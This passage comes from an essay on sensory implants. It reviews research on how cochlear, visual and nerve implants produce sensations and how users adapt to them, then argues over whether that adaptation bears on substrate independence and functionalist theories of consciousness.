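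None of this settles which part of the brain produces the gain in speech understanding. Fallon and colleagues thought changes somewhere in the auditory system probably contributed, but noted that nobody had established that changes in the auditory cortex did.

### Responses to sound and to an implant in the same rats

An implant may take learning partly because it produces patterns of brain activity unlike those that sound produces. Hight and colleagues tested this in four rats. They anaesthetised each rat, laid a grid of 60 electrodes over its auditory cortex and recorded the responses to tones of different frequencies. They then deafened the rat, gave it a cochlear implant with eight electrodes and recorded the responses to stimulation from the implant.

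The researchers analysed the recordings with decoders, programs trained to identify a stimulus from the activity it produces. A decoder trained on some of the responses to tones could identify tones from other responses better than chance. A decoder trained on responses to the implant could likewise identify which of its electrodes had been active. The cortex also kept a rough map of the cochlea under electrical stimulation, which ran in a similar direction to the map for tones but was less sharp.

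Next, the researchers trained a decoder on responses to the tones and used it to predict a tone from each response to the implant. They then measured information transfer, which is how much the predicted tone revealed about which electrode had been active, as a percentage of the maximum possible. It would be 100% if the decoder always predicted the same tone for a given electrode and a different tone for each electrode, even if the order of the tones did not match the order of the electrodes.

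The average was 2.2% for slow changes in voltage and 0.2% for fast ones. The highest figure for any rat was 5.9%. Hight and colleagues conclude that the implant does not produce a degraded version of the normal response, because a decoder should have been able to extract something from a degraded version. They suggest that the pitches people hear through an implant may also be different in kind from those of ordinary sounds.

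The recordings support the first conclusion better than the second. Before testing the decoder, the researchers described each implant response in terms of the patterns that tones had produced across the grid and over time. If this step or the decoder was too rigid, the result would be close to zero even if the two kinds of response had much in common. In its assessment of *Distinct cortical encoding of acoustic and electrical cochlear stimulation*, the journal eLife called the evidence incomplete because it lacked proof that the comparison method worked. A useful check would be to train a decoder on quiet tones and test it on loud ones. Hight's team kept its conclusion about pitch in a June 2026 revision.

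Human users also give reason for caution. Nature Asia notes that some of them understand speech within hours of activation, so a brain that learned to hear through a healthy ear can evidently make some use of an implant's signals at once. Speech may carry over more easily than single tones because implants preserve the changes in loudness that make up much of it. Users with one good ear can also match what they hear through the implant to an ordinary sound, sometimes very closely, which would be hard to explain if the two had nothing in common. Artificial stimulation also need not produce unfamiliar patterns of activity. In *Cortical neuroprostheses improve auditory coding and perception compared to cochlear implants*, mice with implants on the surface of the cortex transferred what they had learned between electrical stimulation and sound without extra training.

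Decoders trained on implant responses could identify the electrodes, so information from the implant had reached the cortex despite the near-zero transfer, but in a form that the tone decoder could not use. If a rat's brain is in a similar position to the tone decoder, it has to learn a new code, and training can help a great deal.

### Silencing the cortex during training

Training changes the auditory cortex, but that alone does not establish that animals need the auditory cortex to learn. The clearest test comes from ferrets adapting to an earplug, not an implant. In *Silencing cortical activity during sound-localization training impairs auditory perceptual learning*, Bajo, Nodal and colleagues (2019) trained ferrets to run to whichever of 12 loudspeakers had just played a burst of noise. In 13 of the animals, they had used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into cells in part of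 the left auditory cortex, so that green light from an implanted fibre stopped many of these cells from firing.

With both ears open, the ferrets found the right loudspeaker about 90% of the time, and silencing the cells made no difference. The researchers then plugged the right ear, and accuracy fell to 26% in a control group and 17% in the group with silenced cells. Over ten days of practice, the control animals recovered almost completely, while those whose cells were silenced during each sound improved much more slowly. Since silencing had not affected their ordinary ability to locate sounds, it must have interfered with learning.

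When the researchers later plugged the ear again and left the light off, the animals that had learned poorly still improved at only about half the rate at which the control group had first learned. When they plugged it a third time and turned the light on to silence the cells again, the animals did no worse than with the light off. The cells seem to have been necessary for the first stage of learning, but not for using what the animals had learned. Bajo and colleagues suggest that the lasting change may be in regions that receive signals from the auditory cortex, possibly below the cortex.

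If implant users learn in a similar way to ferrets with one ear plugged, one brain region may make the learning possible while another stores the result. Changes in the auditory cortex on a scan would then not establish where the learning happened, and the cortex could have been essential even if a scan found no lasting change there. But the comparison is uncertain because the ferrets still have one normal ear.

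The plug disrupted the comparison between the two ears that normally gives a sound's direction. The ferrets recovered mainly by learning to rely on another cue, the way the shape of the open ear alters high frequencies depending on where a sound comes from. They made better use of information that still reached them rather than restoring what the plug had removed.

### The limit on learning

There is a general limit of this kind on what any brain can learn to do with an implant. Let S be the sound presented, D the output of the device and P the cortical response. Mutual information, written I(S;P), is the amount that knowing P reduces uncertainty about S. Its unit is the bit, the amount needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities. If S can affect P only through D, then:

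I(S;P) ≤ I(S;D)

The cortex cannot contain more information about the sound than the device puts out. The proof takes two steps. The information that D and P together provide about S can be added up in either order:

I(S;D) + I(S;P | D) = I(S;P) + I(S;D | P)

The vertical bar means "once we know". The term I(S;P | D) is what the cortical response would add about the sound to someone who already knew the device's output. It is zero, because the sound has no other route to the cortex. Therefore:

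I(S;P) = I(S;D) − I(S;D | P)

The last term is the information in the device's output that the cortical response lacks. This loss can never be negative, so learning can at best reduce it to zero.

Suppose a test uses 16 equally likely speech sounds, so identifying one takes four bits. The device has eight equally likely and perfectly distinguishable outputs, each standing for two of the sounds, so its outputs carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits. At activation, the user confuses the outputs in pairs and can tell apart only four groups of four sounds. This gives the user two bits, and a guess is right a quarter of the time. A user who learns to distinguish all eight outputs has only two sounds to choose between and is right half the time.

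| Listener | Information about the sound | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| At activation | 2 bits | 25% |
| After complete learning | 3 bits | 50% |
| After complete learning, with a cue that separates each pair | 4 bits | 100% |

Learning has doubled the score in this example, but further practice with the device alone would not take the listener beyond three bits. If the device produces exactly the same output for "m" and "n", the auditory cortex cannot recover the difference from that output.

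The last row of the table is possible because a listener has sources of information other than the device. The lips close for "m" and not for "n", so a user who can see the speaker's face may gain the missing bit. Context can also supply it, since only "m" fits in "a cup of tea with ___ilk". If C stands for all such cues, the limit becomes I(S;P) ≤ I(S;D,C), where the right-hand side is the information that the device and the cues provide together. A user who gets better at lip-reading can therefore score higher than the device alone would allow.

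Knowledge of a language can raise scores even when the implant's signal doesn't show which sound in a pair was spoken. Suppose one sound in each pair is nine times as common as the other. A listener who always guesses the more common one will be right 90% of the time instead of 50%, with the same three bits from the device. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a user has found more information in the signal.

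A real implant produces continuously varying currents rather than eight distinct outputs. These currents overlap in the cochlea, and patches of dead nerve cause further losses before the signal reaches the brain. The limit applies at each stage, so the brain can receive no more information through the implant than the worst stage transmits. The number of bits is hard to calculate, and a user whose scores have levelled off may still be below the limit. In the training experiment that Carlyon and Goehring describe, a month of practice improved users' recognition of vowels and consonants without any new device.

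Learning lets the brain use more of the information it already receives, but improvements outside the brain can raise the limit itself by providing more information. A new program might give "m" and "n" different outputs, and a stronger current might make the nerve's response to them more distinct. A better implant could do more. In *Multichannel optical cochlear implants enable spectrally distinct auditory activity*, Albrecht, Koert and colleagues (2026) gave gerbils light-sensitive nerve cells and implants that stimulated these cells with 5 to 10 tiny lamps. Light is easier to confine than current, and they found that the lamps produced more distinct activity in the midbrain than electrical stimulation did.

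### Information and the felt quality of sound

The limit on information does not restrict how an implant can sound. Two users might both distinguish the eight outputs perfectly, though one hears thin, high buzzes and the other hears natural speech sounds. Each would have three bits of information about what the speaker said, because mutual information depends only on which percepts go with which sounds. If the first user's percepts gradually became like the second's, her experience would change greatly while the information stayed the same. The two-octave fall in the pitch some Hybrid users heard from their electrodes could be a change of this kind.

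A percept can also be vivid without carrying any information about the outside world. People hear voices in dreams, and many people with hearing loss hear ringing when there is no sound. The brain must supply much of the character of these experiences, so it could in principle make an implant's sparse signal sound fuller than it is. A user might clearly hear an "m" the speaker never said, because the brain filled in the more likely consonant.

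The limit therefore supports only a narrow claim about what the implant contributes. A user who is deaf without the implant, cannot see the speaker and has no helpful context can distinguish "m" from "n" only if the device preserves some difference between them. No amount of adaptation in her brain can supply that difference, though adaptation may determine what the two consonants sound like to her.

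## Sensations present at first activation and sensations that never shift

Adaptation has had little time to affect what a user feels in the first minutes of stimulation. A sensation that stays the same through years of use is informative because the brain had ample time to change it and did not. Neither kind of sensation controls perfectly for adaptation, but both come closer than rising test scores do.

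### The first sensations

When audiologists first switch on a cochlear implant's microphone, they turn off the processor's optional sound-cleaning features, begin with weak stimulation and raise it until speech is comfortably loud. *Fitting of cochlear implant systems* reports that patients often describe a metallic, robotic sound at this point, but most can already recognise a few words. *Guidelines for Best Practice in the Audiological Management of Adults* notes that many patients leave disappointed because they cannot understand speech straight away. These findings are compatible, since patients can hear sound and recognise a few words without being able to follow a conversation.

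Children's first responses are harder to interpret. *How can near infrared spectroscopy be informative about the brain activation* describes a girl whose implant was switched on a month after surgery. That day she responded to her name and detected the vowels "a", "i" and "u", but not "s", "sh" or "m". She was wearing a hearing aid in her other ear, so these responses may not have been due to the implant.

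Precise descriptions of the first sound are scarce. Dorman and colleagues found it impractical to match voices on the day of activation. Single electrodes are easier to test, and the five people who matched electrodes to tones before their processors were activated evidently heard a pitch, not just a noise, without any everyday practice.

For sight, the clearest evidence comes from people who had electrodes on the visual cortex only briefly. *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects* (Fine and Boynton, 2024) draws on several such experiments, including one that tested 93 electrodes in 13 patients. The patients saw phosphenes and drew them without having had months to learn how.

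Recipients of permanent visual implants usually have a recovery period before the first test. Argus II users returned to the clinic about a month after surgery, when staff calibrated the device and asked what they saw (Saltzmann and Stiles, 2025, *Visual–tactile shape perception in Argus II Participants*). *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing* describes two men with 400 and 512 electrodes in the visual cortex, the first of whom also waited a month. The second gradually lost his sight after a car accident at 17, but when he was 65, his implant still produced phosphenes for the researchers to map. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* reports that 88 of 96 electrodes produced phosphenes in a woman who had been blind for 16 years, though that count comes from a six-month study rather than a first session.

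Touch on a missing hand can also survive years without input. *The benefits of sensation on the experience of a hand* describes two men who received nerve electrodes three and nine years after losing a hand, and who felt the stimulation on the missing hand and fingers. *First-in-human implementation of a bidirectional somatosensory neuroprosthetic system with wireless communication* (Cady, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-dated report of first sensations. Stimulation began two weeks after surgery. One participant, a 63-year-old man who had lost his left hand in 2018 and had never had nerve stimulation before, felt touch in the first session, but mostly in his forearm.

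These reports are good evidence that implants directly affect experience, but they do not show what an implant would do for a brain that had learned nothing. A man who feels a touch on his missing thumb has had decades of experience with a thumb, and the implant may be activating connections that this experience shaped.

A quick result can also mislead. *The unexpected sight* (Alfaro, Soo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 65-year-old man who had been completely blind for more than three years after damage to both optic nerves. Two days after researchers implanted 100 electrodes in his visual cortex, he told them during a test of some of the electrodes that he could see lights and movement in front of him. The test pulses carried no information about the room, yet he correctly described the position of a researcher's arms every time.

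The man's natural sight had partly returned. He could see with the implant switched off, and 18 months after surgeons removed it, his visual acuity was still about 11 times better than the team's estimate of his acuity before implantation. The cause is unknown, but his left pupil had responded just visibly to light before the operation, so some of the nerve may have survived. His own visual system had changed within two days, so an early sensation can be attributed to the device only if it starts and stops with the current, as phosphenes from individual electrodes do.

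### A touch that stayed in the wrong place

When an electrode stimulates the nerve in an amputee's arm, the person feels a touch somewhere on the missing hand. The place depends on which nerve fibres the current reaches, and surgeons cannot choose it in advance. A sensor on the artificial thumb may therefore produce a sensation of touch on the palm. The mismatch would not matter much if the brain gradually moved the sensation to where the user sees the contact.

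*Chronic Use of a Sensitized Bionic Hand* (Ortiz-Catalan, Mastinu and colleagues, 2020) tested this in three men in their forties who had lost an arm above the elbow. Each had an artificial arm anchored to the bone, which he controlled through electrodes on his muscles. A cuff of electrodes around a nerve supplied the sense of touch. Pressure on the artificial thumb made one of the cuff's electrodes pulse for up to five seconds at a time, faster for firmer pressure. The men wore the arm for most of the day and used it for ordinary tasks.

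| Participant | Where he felt contact with the thumb | Months tracked before connection | Months tracked after | Stimulation per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Palm, on the little-finger side | 27 | 28 | 20 minutes |
| 2 | Lower pad of the thumb | 10 | 8 | 59 minutes |
| 3 | Tip of the middle finger | 6 | 10 | 45 minutes |

To track the sensation, the researchers delivered pulses just strong enough to feel through the connected electrode and others, in random order. The men said the pulses felt like the tip of a pen, and marked the spot on a picture of a hand. Between tests, usually weeks or months apart, the spot typically moved by a millimetre or less.

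Small movements could still add up if they all went towards the thumb. The researchers checked for this with a measure called vector strength. If the spot moves a distance d in direction θ between one test and the next, then:

vector strength = √[(Σ d sin θ)² + (Σ d cos θ)²] ÷ Σ d

The score is the straight-line distance between the spot's first and last positions, divided by the total distance it travelled. A spot that drifts steadily in one direction scores 1, and one that moves away and then returns to its starting point scores 0. The researchers compared each man's score with 10,000 simulated paths that changed direction at random, and none of the three scores differed significantly from chance.

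With only 7 to 12 measurements per man, this test could miss a slow drift, but the drift would have to be very slow. Even if all 11 of the first man's steps had been a full millimetre in the same direction, the touch would have moved about a centimetre, far short of the distance required, which was most of the width of his palm.

Stronger stimulation gave the same result. At the highest intensity used in daily life, the men felt the touch over a larger area, and the outline of that area was nearly identical before and after the study. The men also reported no change in phone interviews, which were weekly at first and then monthly for a year.

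With use, the men did become better at telling pulse frequencies apart, grow more confident with the arm and come to describe it as part of their bodies. Like the women whose implants kept sounding high-pitched, they got used to the sensation and made better use of it, but one of its basic features stayed the same.

Ortiz-Catalan and colleagues are cautious about the result. The men may not have looked at the hand often enough to notice the mismatch. Several fingers also touch a grasped object at about the same time, so a touch on the wrong finger might not seem wrong, although two of the three men felt the touch somewhere other than a fingertip. Deliberate training, with a visual cue at the desired spot every time the electrode fires, might still shift the sensation. The evidence for a fixed location also comes mainly from two of the men, because at high intensity the area where the second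 man felt the touch already overlapped the sensor's position.

### Studies in which touch moved or spread

The 63-year-old in Cady and colleagues' study seems to be a counterexample. After the first session, he felt more and more of the touches in his missing hand instead of his forearm. He received stimulation on nine days in the laboratory, spread over 15 weeks, before an infection forced surgeons to remove the implant. The other participant, who had lost his hand in 2004 and had already received eight years of nerve stimulation, showed no such trend in more than two years.

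Cady and colleagues suggest that the newcomer's brain had reorganised after the amputation, so signals from the hand's nerves at first produced sensations in the arm. They suggest that stimulation then restored the earlier arrangement, and they note similar shifts in earlier users of arm and leg implants. The comparison between their two participants fits this idea, but the same man had both the more recent amputation and no earlier stimulation, so it cannot show which made the difference.

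A change around the electrodes is another possible explanation. Surgery inflames the tissue, and scar tissue then forms and holds the cuff in place. Cady and colleagues report that the current needed to produce a sensation usually takes about 20 weeks to stabilise, and this man's implant was removed before then. If a cuff shifted slightly, its current would reach different fibres. The sensations moved towards the hand for the cuff on the median nerve but not for the one on the ulnar nerve. This fits a local change, though the brain could also have reorganised its response to only one nerve. In Ortiz-Catalan and colleagues' study, the cuffs had been in place for at least eight months before the sensor was connected, so they had probably settled.

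The two teams also measured location differently. Cady and colleagues asked participants to draw the area where they felt each touch, then divided the area shared by two drawings by the total area they covered. Identical drawings score 1, and two equal patches that overlap by half score a third. The newcomer's average was below 0.1 for both nerves, and the experienced man's ranged from 0.1 to 0.3. These scores may overstate the instability, because a slight movement of a small sensation can lower the score sharply. Two pen-tip marks side by side would score zero, even though Ortiz-Catalan and colleagues would record a movement of only a millimetre or two. Such small movements cannot account for a shift from the forearm to the hand.

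In *Long-Term Home-Use of Sensory-Motor-Integrated Bidirectional Bionic Prosthetic Arms*, Schofield, Shell and colleagues (2020) found that the sensation of touch spread. Their three participants had had surgery that redirected nerves from the lost hand into the skin of the chest or upper arm, so that pressure on this skin felt like a touch on the missing hand. Two women each took home an artificial arm with small robotic pushers that pressed the matching patch of skin whenever the artificial hand touched something. The third, a man, used an arm without touch feedback.

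At the start and again two years later, the researchers pressed a grid of points on each participant's skin with equal force and asked what they felt. The share of points that produced a sensation in the missing hand rose from 79% to 92% in one woman and from 59% to 80% in the other. The man's share rose from 90% to 94%, which was not a significant change. The women's sensations grew mostly in the parts of the missing hand that matched the parts of the artificial hand with sensors. One woman's sensations of the thumb and index finger also began to blend, perhaps because the artificial hand always moved those fingers together.

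The man is a weak control because he started at 90% and had little room to improve. Still, the growth in the matching areas is hard to explain as chance, and it took little practice. In the two months before the final tests, the women wore their arms for only about five hours a week, far less than the men in Ortiz-Catalan and colleagues' study. The amount of use therefore does not explain why only one team found a change.

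A more likely reason is how closely the locations of the sensor and the sensation matched. In Schofield and colleagues' study, they matched from the start, so what the women saw and felt agreed, and the brain only had to strengthen an existing sensation. Ortiz-Catalan and colleagues asked whether a sensation would move to a different part of the hand. Their paper and Cady and colleagues' both cite another home trial in which sensations that were already close to the sensors became better aligned with them. The kind of stimulation may matter too, because pressing on skin activates natural touch receptors, while a cuff bypasses them.

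In these studies, a felt touch could grow, sharpen or return to the hand, but nobody felt it move across the hand to a sensor's location. These results have some relevance to the wider dispute over how far the adult cortex can reorganise, but three small studies of felt location cannot settle it.

### Practice with artificial sight

Researchers often describe artificial sight as something users have to learn. Shah and colleagues describe phosphenes as stable but abstract cues that gain meaning through memory and the other senses. Users of two retinal implants compared what they saw to flickering lights or the lights of the Eiffel Tower, and built a personal "lexicon of flashes" during long training. On this account, users come to use the sensations differently as they learn what the flashes indicate, but the flashes need not come to look like a door or a face.

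Studies of long-term users mostly measure this kind of skill. Saltzmann and Stiles tested 11 people who had used the Argus II for between 10 months and 10 years. In one task, participants felt a flat shape through a cloth, then looked at a white shape on black felt through the implant and judged whether the two were the same. Among people with up to 42 months of use, those with more experience did better. Beyond that point there was no significant relationship. The study compared different people rather than following each over time, so the experienced users may have been better from the start. Participants also varied in how often they used the device, from daily to once a month, and those who had been blind for longer did worse. The scores do not show whether the shapes came to look any different with use.

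It is also unclear whether the sensations produced by newer devices change over time. *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision* (Weener, Khachatryan and Baziyan, 2026) lists gains of up to eight lines on an eye chart four years after surgery with the PRIMA retinal implant. But those users could magnify the image, and a chart measures what people can read rather than how the sensations look. In the woman with 96 cortical electrodes, fast electrical activity near the electrodes weakened and became less synchronised over six months. The review that describes her case interprets this as the cortex adapting rather than the device failing, but the recordings cannot show whether her phosphenes looked different.

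Learning is probably difficult for several reasons. In a healthy retina, some cells signal that light has appeared and others that it has gone. Current retinal implants typically activate both at once, as Caravaca-Rodriguez, Gaytan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Implications of Neural Plasticity in Retinal Prosthesis*. The retina has also rewired itself during the disease, and touch or hearing may have taken over parts of the visual cortex. Caravaca-Rodriguez and colleagues leave open whether changing this rewiring could improve what users see.

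Fine and Boynton's model suggests that much of what users of cortical implants see depends on how the cortex is organised. Each cell in the primary visual cortex responds to a small patch of the visual field, called its receptive field. The model estimates how strongly an electrode drives each nearby cell, then predicts the phosphene by adding up the cells' receptive fields, weighted by how strongly each cell is driven. Most of the model's settings come from separate studies of the visual cortex, largely in monkeys, yet it predicts fairly well how the size of patients' phosphenes varies with position in the visual field (a correlation of 0.88).

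The model has a surprising consequence for where electrodes should go. A large part of the visual cortex serves the centre of gaze, so it seems natural to pack electrodes there to get a sharper image. Let x be the distance from the centre of gaze in degrees. With the values that Fine and Boynton usually use:

position on the cortex in millimetres = 15 × ln(x + 0.5)

size of a receptive field in degrees = 0.16 + 0.08x

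The first formula implies that one degree of the visual field takes up about 15 ÷ (x + 0.5) millimetres of cortex. If a phosphene is about as large as a receptive field, then electrodes have to be at least this far apart for their phosphenes to be separate:

spacing ≈ (0.16 + 0.08x) × 15 ÷ (x + 0.5)

This gives about 4.8 mm at the centre of gaze but only 1.5 mm at five degrees away from it. Extra electrodes in the central area would mostly produce overlapping phosphenes. Smaller electrodes would not help much, because the receptive fields set a lower limit on phosphene size.

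People with normal sight see details much finer than a single receptive field, because the brain interprets the pattern of activity across hundreds or thousands of cells. An electrode activates neighbouring cells together instead of in the pattern a real object would produce. A user could learn to interpret the resulting blob, but practice would not make the electrode produce that pattern.

The model's success without a term for learning does not establish that learning changes phosphenes very little, because the data on phosphene size came from people who had the electrodes only briefly. The prediction about spacing is also uncertain. In simulations of a device with very small electrodes, Fine and Boynton found that neighbouring electrodes did not produce distinguishable phosphenes, but the woman with 96 electrodes reported separate sensations from some electrodes only 0.4 mm apart.

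Learning could help more with combining phosphenes into shapes. In one experiment that Fine and Boynton simulate, people could not recognise a letter when researchers stimulated all its electrodes at once, but could when researchers stimulated them in sequence, as if tracing the letter. The model predicts the right phosphenes in both cases, so Fine and Boynton suspect that people fail to group simultaneous phosphenes into one figure. Training may improve this, since the woman with 96 electrodes learned to recognise letters such as "L" and "O". Some of the skill may also carry over from ordinary sight. *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces* describes monkeys that learned to recognise letters by eye and then recognised them in patterns of phosphenes.

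Results so far are modest. *Advances in neuroprostheses* reports that blind users of the 60-electrode Orion implant could locate fist-sized targets and detect a moving bar. Practice may well improve these skills, but there is little evidence that it changes how a single phosphene looks.

### Immediate experience and its realizer

People with sensory implants hear, see flashes or feel touch without needing months to adapt. But these first sensations are crude, and hearing a metallic voice on the first day doesn't show that the richer hearing a year later could have occurred without learning.

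An immediate sensation doesn't show whether the device is part of the experience's realizer or only causes the experience. Before Alfaro and colleagues operated on their blind participant, they used magnetic pulses from outside his head to find a part of the cortex where stimulation reliably made him see phosphenes. He saw them without months of training, but nobody would conclude that the magnet was part of the realizer of his visual experience. The magnet caused activity in his brain, and that activity alone may have realized the experience.

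Unlike a magnet, an implant sends a detailed signal for as long as the user wears it. But a loudspeaker also sends a detailed, sustained signal, and for a person with normal hearing it is plainly a cause of the experience and not a part of it. A signal's speed, detail and duration therefore do not show that the device helps make up the experience rather than only causing it.

The touch that never moved is also compatible with both biological and functionalist theories of consciousness. The sensor and electronics determined when the men felt a touch and how strong it was, while the nerve fibres that the current reached determined where they felt it. A defender of a biological theory can point out that those fibres lead to living tissue that may realize the experience, and a functionalist can say that activity in them has kept its old role of signalling contact at a certain place on the hand.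 The men also became better at telling pulse frequencies apart, so the fixed location does not mean that their brains stayed the same. Their case shows only that the location of a sensation can stay the same through whatever brain changes accompany that kind of learning.

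## Does adaptation show that the biological remainder does the essential work?

Suppose an audiologist leaves a cochlear implant's settings unchanged for a year. The device sends the same pulses for the word "ship" in December as it did in January, but the user now hears a word where she once heard a thin buzz. The improvement must therefore have come from her living tissue. In some users of the short Hybrid array, the pitch heard from one electrode fell by more than two octaves, so living tissue seems able to change the sensation itself as well as the listener's use of it.

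A critic of substrate independence can add that an implant sends its signals to a brain that already sustains experience. Most adult users heard for years before they went deaf. *Neural Substrate Expansion for the Restoration of Brain Function* contrasts sensory implants, which only connect the brain to the outside world and "typically require an intact brain for optimal usage", with devices that do part of the brain's own processing. One such device, a hippocampal prosthesis, predicts the hippocampus's outputs from its inputs and stimulates the output regions to match. According to the paper, it appears to have restored memory in animals after a drug had disabled the hippocampus.

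Experiments that stimulate the brain directly also help the critic. *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle* (Mckilliam, 2024) describes one in which Rangarajan and colleagues applied current to the fusiform gyrus, which contains areas that respond to faces, in patients undergoing tests for epilepsy. The current altered how the patients experienced faces but did not affect the rest of their consciousness. Nothing had changed in their eyes, so the difference must have arisen in the brain. If hearing works the same way, whatever is in the ear only starts a process that living tissue completes.

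The critic concludes that the biological remainder does the essential work, and that implants therefore don't support substrate independence. Most of the facts in this argument are correct, but "essential" can mean several things, and the evidence from adaptation supports the claim in only one of those senses.

### Three meanings of "essential"

The remainder might be essential because it helps to cause the experience, because it does the learning, or because it is the experience's realizer.

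| Role | Claim about the biological remainder | What adaptation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Without it, the implant's pulses would not lead to hearing | Very little, since this is already clear at activation |
| Learner | Without changes in it, hearing would not have improved as much | Direct evidence |
| Realizer | Activity in it makes up the experience of hearing | Very little |

We can know that the biological remainder helps to cause hearing without watching a user improve, because a cochlear implant would be useless to someone whose auditory nerve could not respond.

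Adaptation supports the claim that the biological remainder does the learning, although louder stimulation and refitting account for some of the improvement. The best evidence is that deafened rats learned to use an implant faster when researchers stimulated the locus coeruleus.

Evidence that tissue learns does not establish that it is also the realizer. The ferrets, for example, needed part of their auditory cortex to learn to cope with an earplug, but not to use what they had learned. Some changes also occur early in the auditory pathway, such as the recovery of large brainstem synapses in deaf kittens with implants. *Does neural computation feel like something?* points out that only some levels of the brain's processing give rise to conscious experience, and that nobody knows why. If the brainstem is one of the unconscious levels, it could learn a great deal and improve a person's hearing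 without realizing any of the experience of hearing.

Conversely, tissue could realize an experience without changing much. The amputees who felt the artificial thumb's contacts in the wrong place kept feeling them there for months or years. Something realized those sensations, even though their location never adapted. So whether tissue adapts is a poor guide to whether it realizes an experience.

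### Telling a cause from a realizer

Mckilliam suggests that researchers can often separate causes from realizers by checking whether influence runs in both directions. If changing a component changes the experience, and changing the experience changes the component, the component is probably part of the mechanism underlying the experience.

Mckilliam illustrates this with a car. The starter motor gets the engine running, but pressing the accelerator afterwards has no effect on it, so it is a cause of the wheels' turning but not part of the mechanism that keeps them turning. A turbocharger is part of that mechanism in cars that have one, even though other cars run without it, because the engine's exhaust drives it and it feeds compressed air back to the engine.

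A cochlear implant seems more like a starter motor, which starts the engine but doesn't drive the car, except that the implant has to keep running. Changing its pulses changes what the user hears. But if she shifts her attention from one voice to another, her experience changes even though the processor handles the sound as before.

A complication is that a user who finds a sound too loud can turn the device down, so her experience changes the implant. A radio listener's experience changes the radio in the same way when he adjusts the volume, yet nobody would count the radio as part of his experience. Mckilliam handles a similar case, in which a candle flame and the oxygen in a room affect each other, by requiring that a component also be physically part of the system. This works for the candle, but a defender of substrate independence might dispute whether an implant is part of the user's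 hearing system. The test therefore gives only a tentative reason to class today's implants as causes.

Switching components off does not settle the matter either. Miller (2014), in *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness*, points out that if researchers disable some neural activity and an experience disappears, the activity may have supported the experience without being part of it. If the experience survives, the activity may still have been part of it, because other activity may have been enough to sustain the experience. Miller compares this to Jenga, in which players pull blocks from a tower until it falls. The blocks left just before the fall are enough to keep the tower standing, but neural activity that is enough to sustain an experience need not be the same set of activity that makes it up. Similarly, if an implant user hears nothing after taking off her processor, this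 shows that she needs it to hear, but she would need it whether it caused her experience or helped realize it.

None of these tests measures whether the experience improved with practice. They also give much the same result for living sense organs as for artificial ones. Mckilliam notes that researchers usually treat the retina as an upstream cause of conscious vision, so a healthy retina and a retinal implant both count as causes of the experience rather than parts of its substrate. The same is true of a cochlear implant and, probably, the hair cells it replaced.

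A functionalist can accept the claim that the biological remainder contains the whole realizer of an implant user's hearing, because functionalism does not imply that human experience currently occurs anywhere but in neurons. Functionalists and their opponents disagree about whether anything else could do the same job. *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"* warns against settling this question by definition. If researchers define the neural basis of an experience as activity that the experience cannot occur without, they rule out in advance that a silicon brain prosthesis could preserve consciousness, or that a different group of neurons in the same brain could produce the same experience.

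*Neural Correlates of Consciousness Meet the Theory of Identity* argues that the neural activity underlying a type of conscious state is identical with that state, rather than a cause of it. If hearing a certain note is a certain type of neural activity, then a silicon system without that type of activity could not hear the note. This would be a serious problem for substrate independence, but it follows from the identity theory, which would be just as plausible if implant users never improved.

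### Why functionalists expect learning to matter

Learning is a functional change, so functionalists do not have to regard the adapting brain as a nuisance. When a user learns to hear "ship" instead of a buzz, the same pulses come to have different effects in her brain and on what she says and does. This weakens the critic's argument, which is most persuasive if functionalists do have to regard adaptation as a nuisance.

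Functionalists of more than one kind can expect learning to alter experience. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar describes mainstream functionalism as the view that having a mind depends on the detailed organisation of processing throughout the brain, including its internal wiring. He defends a more liberal version, on which only the relation between the brain's inputs and outputs matters. Learning changes both the wiring and that relation. Pelczar also places the brain's input surface at the sensory neurons that receive signals from the body, so on either version a cochlear implant lies outside that surface, as the hair cells do.

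Chalmers's principle does not conflict with adaptation either, because it covers only systems with the same fine-grained organisation. A brain after a year of implant use is organised differently from how it was at activation, so the principle does not imply that its experiences are the same. A change in experience without any change in organisation would be a problem for functionalism, but the studies of implant users do not show this.

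### Adaptation to living parts

The brain can also adapt to new biological parts. If surgeons grew new hair cells in a deaf person's ear, but the cells connected to nerve fibres an octave too high, voices would sound squeaky at first, and the patient's brain might gradually adjust. By the same reasoning, the critic would have to conclude that the rest of the nervous system did the essential work and that the hair cells, though living tissue, did not, because they stayed the same while hearing improved.

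Brains routinely adapt without artificial parts. A child's brain adjusts as the child's limbs grow, and the ferrets had to relearn where sounds came from after one ear was plugged. After an arm amputation, about a third of patients in some studies felt touches on the face as touches on the missing hand, with different places on the face corresponding to different fingers. *Why the Brain Knows More than We Do* interprets this as evidence of a highly plastic brain. Researchers dispute how far the cortex reorganises after amputation, but the changed sensations occurred without an implant.

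Whether the brain adapts to a new part depends on how much the part's signals differ from what the brain is used to, and on how well the brain can still learn. Cochlear implants require a lot of adaptation because their signals are coarse and their electrodes are often misplaced, and a living replacement with the same faults would require it too.

The critic could accept this and say that sense organs, living or artificial, never do the essential work. That is reasonable, but it concerns where in the nervous system experience arises and does not show that those parts have to be alive.

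### Dividing the credit

One could ask how much of a user's hearing comes from the device and how much from the brain. Some questions of this form do have answers. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010) gives the example of a particle that accelerates under both gravity and electricity. A physicist can calculate the gravitational force from Newton's law and the electrical force from Coulomb's law, then say which contributes more. This works because the forces add up, and each is the same size whether or not the other is present.

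The device and the brain do not combine in this way. Take again the invented patient whose word scores improved over a year.

| | Brain not adapted | Brain adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Device off | 10% | 10% |
| Device on | 30% | 60% |

Switching the device on adds 20 points if her brain has not adapted and 50 if it has. Adaptation adds nothing when the device is off and 30 points when it is on. The interaction is the amount by which the final score exceeds what the separate effects would predict:

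interaction = 60 − (10 + 20 + 0) = 30 points

Those 30 points appear only when the device is on and the brain has adapted. The critic compares the two scores in the bottom row, where only the brain differs, and credits the brain with the whole improvement. One could equally compare the two scores in the right-hand column, where only the device differs, and credit the device with everything above 10%. Both comparisons are correct, but neither measures a share that belongs to the brain or the device alone.

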